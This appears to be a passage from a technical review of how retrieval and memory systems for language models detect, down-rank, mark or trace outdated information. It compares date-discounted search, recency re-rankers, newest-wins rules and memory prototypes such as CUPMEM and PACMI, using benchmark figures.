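If outdated documents resemble these wrong answers, Llama may label a guideline superseded in one prompt and treat it as valid in the next. The suggestion that models need further alignment assumes instead that they recognise information as outdated and use it anyway. Rewarding Llama for acting on its judgement would do little if it did not make that judgement when it answered. Training would first have to teach it to check whether a document is still valid without being asked.

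## Removing or marking old passages before the model answers

A developer can have other software check whether a document still applies and remove or label old text in the prompt, instead of training the model to do the check. In the memory test, removing the old statement from the prompt eliminated all of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. But Poikarayil and colleagues already knew which statement was old, whereas a real system has to work it out.

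### Filtering by date

The simplest method is to favour recent documents. HoH's search engine ranks documents by keywords, and Ouyang and colleagues modified it to lower a document's score with age, following a bell curve. They then measured hit rates, the share of questions for which a given version of the document appears in the results.

| Search results | Current version found | Old version found |
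|---|---|---|
| Top 5, no discount | 87% | 88% |
| Top 5, with discount | 70% | 50% |
| Top 20, no discount | 94% | 94% |
| Top 20, with discount | 78% | 59% |

The discount lowered the top-five hit rate by 39 points for old versions, but also by 17 points for current ones.

A discount for age lowers the score of every old document, including those that are still correct. HoH sets today's date as 1 November 2024, when the current page, naming Lord Ashton, was four months old and the outdated one, naming Lord de Mauley, was five. Suppose the discount halves a document's score at three months (an invented setting). A document that is *t* months old keeps 0.5^((*t*/3)²) of its score, which is 29% for the current page and 15% for the outdated one. The current page ranks higher, but a page about some other royal post edited yesterday keeps nearly all of its score and could push both out of the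 results.

Two research systems, MRAG and TempRALM, take time into account when choosing passages. The next table shows hit rates for the top five passages, all measured with the same embedding model.

| Method | Current passage found | Old passage found |
|---|---|---|
| HoH's usual method | 73% | 55% |
| TempRALM | 47% | 24% |
| MRAG | 32% | 6% |

MRAG removes nearly all the old passages, but for at least 62% of questions it retrieves neither the old passage nor the current one. Ouyang and colleagues measured only retrieval for these two systems, but a rough ceiling for MRAG's accuracy with Llama-70B is about 39%. This assumes the model answers every question correctly when it has the current passage, and a tenth of the others, which is about its success rate without documents. HoH's usual system scored 51.7% with the same model, even after losing a point for each wrong answer. A filter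 as strict as MRAG's would reduce harmful answers mainly by leaving the model without evidence.

### Re-ranking with dates

A re-ranker sorts the retrieved text again before it reaches the model. An ordinary re-ranker only measures relevance more carefully. In HoH, it raised the hit rate for current passages from 73% to 78% and for old ones from 55% to 57%.

Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker that also considers age. It takes the four documents most similar to the question and gives each a score:

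score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains explicit wording about one piece of guidance replacing another.

As an invented example, suppose a collection covers 2004 to 2024 and contains two documents about preventing fractures. The old one, from 2008, has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 0.2. The current one, from 2024, has a similarity of 0.70 and a recency of 1. Neither mentions that the old advice has been superseded.

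| Dates | Old document | Current document | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 | Current |
| Missing | 0.40 | 0.35 | Old |
| Swapped | 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 | Old |

If the current document contained a statement that it replaced earlier advice, the 0.1 bonus would rank it first even without dates. But a simple search for such wording might give the same bonus to an old document marked "superseded".

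Ahmed and colleagues tested the re-ranker on collections with one current and two outdated documents per question. The table shows the share of failures with ranking by similarity alone and with the re-ranker.

| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen-7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen-7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

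With correct dates, failures fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes was significant. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields, which is worse than ignoring dates.

More than half of the answers still failed with correct dates. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the documents, because the failure rates seem to include questions that the model also gets wrong without them. The 1,496 recorded answers match all 187 medical and legal questions across two models, two rankings and two date conditions, which suggests that no questions were excluded.

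The formula also helps little when the documents are close in age. In a collection that goes back to 1984, the 2020 memo on *Chevron* has a recency value of 0.90 and the 2024 ruling that overruled *Chevron* has 1.00, so the ruling gains only 0.05 points over the memo. The memo still comes first if its similarity is more than 0.10 higher.

In an idealised test, a simple preference for the newest document eliminated all 16 failures among 66 GPT-4o answers and all 27 among 77 Claude answers. Ahmed and colleagues warn against treating this result as a realistic estimate.

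### Fixed rules in code

If stored facts have a reliable order, a program can pick the newest one without asking a language model to compare them. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (originally titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*), Reddy and Challaram (2026) propose extracting the evidence in one step and applying the rule for resolving conflicts in another.

Reddy and Challaram use the same memory test as Poikarayil and colleagues. The test suits a fixed rule because the statement with the highest number is always the newest. They report that existing systems do badly on it. On questions about a single fact, plain keyword search scores 48%, the memory product Mem0 scores 18%, and Zep, which stores facts in a graph with dates, scores 7%. No system exceeds 7% on questions that combine several facts.

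The rule's own contribution is harder to determine. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that Reddy and Challaram's comparison changed the prompt, the format and the model's randomness setting as well as the rule.

*MemTxn* (2026) gives an example of such rules. Its program treats two stored statements as about the same thing if their descriptions share at least 60% of their distinct words. It treats them as conflicting if they also come from different sources and their values share less than 80% of their distinct words. For example, the descriptions "Master of the Horse holder" and "Master of the Horse current holder" share five of six words (83%), while the values "Lord de Mauley" and "Lord Ashton of Hyde" share one of six (17%). If the statements came from different sources, the program would detect a conflict, and a newest-wins rule would choose Lord Ashton.

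This would fail for the cyclist with the broken leg, because the remarks about cycling and the injury share hardly any words. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested a detector that looks for opposed wording in stored notes about a user. The detector found only 18% of the conflicts. Those conflicts also have no single right answer, so an assistant that always picked the newest note would settle questions it should ask the user about.

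A newest-wins rule doesn't establish what is true either, as *MemTxn* acknowledges. In the memory test, a model following this rule would answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*.

*MoM* (2026) tested a memory system on 140 cases where two reports gave different locations for an object, and nothing showed which was more recent or more reliable until a later check settled the question. The system stored both locations as contested, then recorded the answer once the check arrived, and 97.9% of its final answers were correct. When a model instead had to reread the raw reports each time, it noticed the conflict in 96.4% of cases before the check but answered correctly in only 57.1% after it. Noticing that two statements conflict is evidently much easier than keeping track of which one turned out to be right.

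### Deciding when new information arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, also resolves conflicts between facts in storage, but uses a language model to find them. It sorts facts about a user into predefined categories, such as health and mobility or routine and transport. If the user mentions a broken leg, for example, the model extracts the new fact, predicts which other categories it might affect, and checks whether the facts stored there still hold.

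The system marks each fact as active or stale. For example, if the user can no longer cycle to work but has not mentioned another way of getting there, the system marks the current commute as unknown. When a question arrives, the model receives active facts as current and stale ones as history, and a separate step checks whether the question assumes that a stale fact is still true.

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed on STALE. GPT-4o-mini produced the answers both with and without CUPMEM.

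| Question | Invalidation | GPT-4o-mini alone | With CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Direct | 30 | 91 |
| Recognition | Knock-on | 9.5 | 89 |
| False premise | Direct | 0 | 78 |
| False premise | Knock-on | 0 | 75 |
| Help request | Direct | 11 | 32 |
| Help request | Knock-on | 1.5 | 43 |
| All questions | Both | 8.7 | 68.0 |

Less than a fifth of the overall gain came from help requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did better on them without CUPMEM. The automatic judge was strict on these requests, but correcting for that would raise CUPMEM's scores only to about 38% and 52%.

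CUPMEM leaves a large gap between recognising a change and acting on it. By the published scores, it recognised 182 of the 200 direct changes but passed 64 of the help requests, so it recognised the change and still failed the request in at least 118 scenarios. The minimum for GPT-4o-mini alone is 38. Total failed requests fell from 178 with GPT-4o-mini alone to 136 with CUPMEM, so the larger gap does not mean that recognition made the advice worse.

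The benchmark also can't measure whether CUPMEM marks too many facts as stale. All 1,200 questions concern facts that have changed, so a system wouldn't lose points for wrongly retiring valid ones. The fixed categories are another limit, and Chao and colleagues describe CUPMEM as a targeted prototype. CUPMEM cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem.

### Tracing what depends on an old fact

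PACMI, by Wang and colleagues, also records which memories depend on which. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has a free room on 10 January, concluded that the hotel suits the trip, and decided to book it. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical. Memories on similar subjects that don't depend on the note stay active.

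On a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing system made 29. The whole difference came from the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact. PACMI handles these with a separate module that checks for a false premise and, if it finds one, adds both the outdated fact and the current one to the prompt. Without this module, errors on these questions rose from 3 to 50.

Tracing dependencies made much less difference. It was necessary for marking the affected conclusions and decisions correctly, but removing it raised the number of wrong answers only from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The test may have been too small to show a benefit, because each case had only six stored memories and the new evidence nearly always reached the prompt anyway. Wang and colleagues supplied the links between memories, which a real system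 would have to infer.

A simplified version of CUPMEM did poorly in the same test, which suggests that removing old text is not enough. It left superseded memories out of the prompt for questions about the present and always included the new evidence, but it correctly answered only 43% of the questions with an outdated premise. When a question contains the old fact, the model still reads it there, even after the system has removed it from the stored notes.

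A prompt can contain a lot of outdated text without making the model's answers much less accurate. When Wang and colleagues stopped PACMI from using its validity labels to choose memories, the share of outdated entries among those retrieved for questions about the present rose from 34% to 56%, but overall accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%. The premise check was still in place, so when a question relied on an outdated fact, the prompt still identified that fact and its replacement.

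### Questions about the past

Deleting old text would also make some questions about the past impossible to answer. A lawyer trying to understand a 2020 ruling, for example, may need to read about *Chevron*.

Wang and colleagues tested a system that rewrites old memories when new evidence arrives. It answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past. In one case, it had replaced a user's home city, Berlin, with Singapore, and could no longer answer when asked where the user had lived before Singapore.

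Turning off PACMI's preservation of old memories caused the same problem. Accuracy on questions about the past fell from 100% to 36%, while errors on the other 200 questions rose from 3 to 6. Removing the history therefore brought no benefit, even for questions about the present. Marking a memory as superseded instead keeps it available when someone needs it.

### Who would supply the expiry date

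A validity boundary marks a document in this way, and large models used such boundaries almost perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend that retrieval systems store when guidance applies and what replaced it, along with its publication date.

Courts already come closest to providing this. The decision that overruled *Chevron* has a date and names the case it overrules. Medical guidance can be harder to follow automatically. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals, automated capture worked for only 39. The other pages blocked it or were unavailable, and a program that monitored guidelines for changes could have the same problem.

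For sources with a version history, software could estimate the boundary by comparing copies, much as HoH does. The June and July copies of Wikipedia show that the entry on the Master of the Horse changed during June 2024. HoH's small classifier distinguished changes of fact from other edits with 96.8% accuracy. But an edit only shows when someone updated the page, which may be long after the fact itself changed.

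A language model could also estimate when old advice expired, but mistakes like Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms about current medical documents would then enter the record. A wrong expiry date could do more damage than a missing one, because a model that reliably follows correct dates would probably follow incorrect ones too.

The rest of the system also has to use the mark, which Graphiti's default search does not.

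### Judging validity and acting on it

These results suggest that capable models fail mainly at working out what is still valid, and much less often once the prompt states it. The large models succeeded when given explicit expiry dates, and PACMI's answering model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 97 of 100 questions right when the prompt identified the outdated premise and the current fact.

A model can still use the information incorrectly. In one of PACMI's three errors, the prompt identified London as the user's former home and San Francisco as the current one, but the model rejected London and never mentioned San Francisco. Small models are also much less reliable at following expiry dates.

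CUPMEM's low scores on help requests are harder to explain. The system usually had the right fact stored, since it passed about 90% of the recognition questions. But a request for a commute plan doesn't mention a leg or a bicycle, so the system may not have retrieved the injury, or GPT-4o-mini may have received it and planned a bike ride anyway. Repeating the failed requests with the relevant fact placed directly in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If most of the new answers passed, the main problem would be finding the right fact for the request, and a model trained to act on its own warnings would still fail without that fact.
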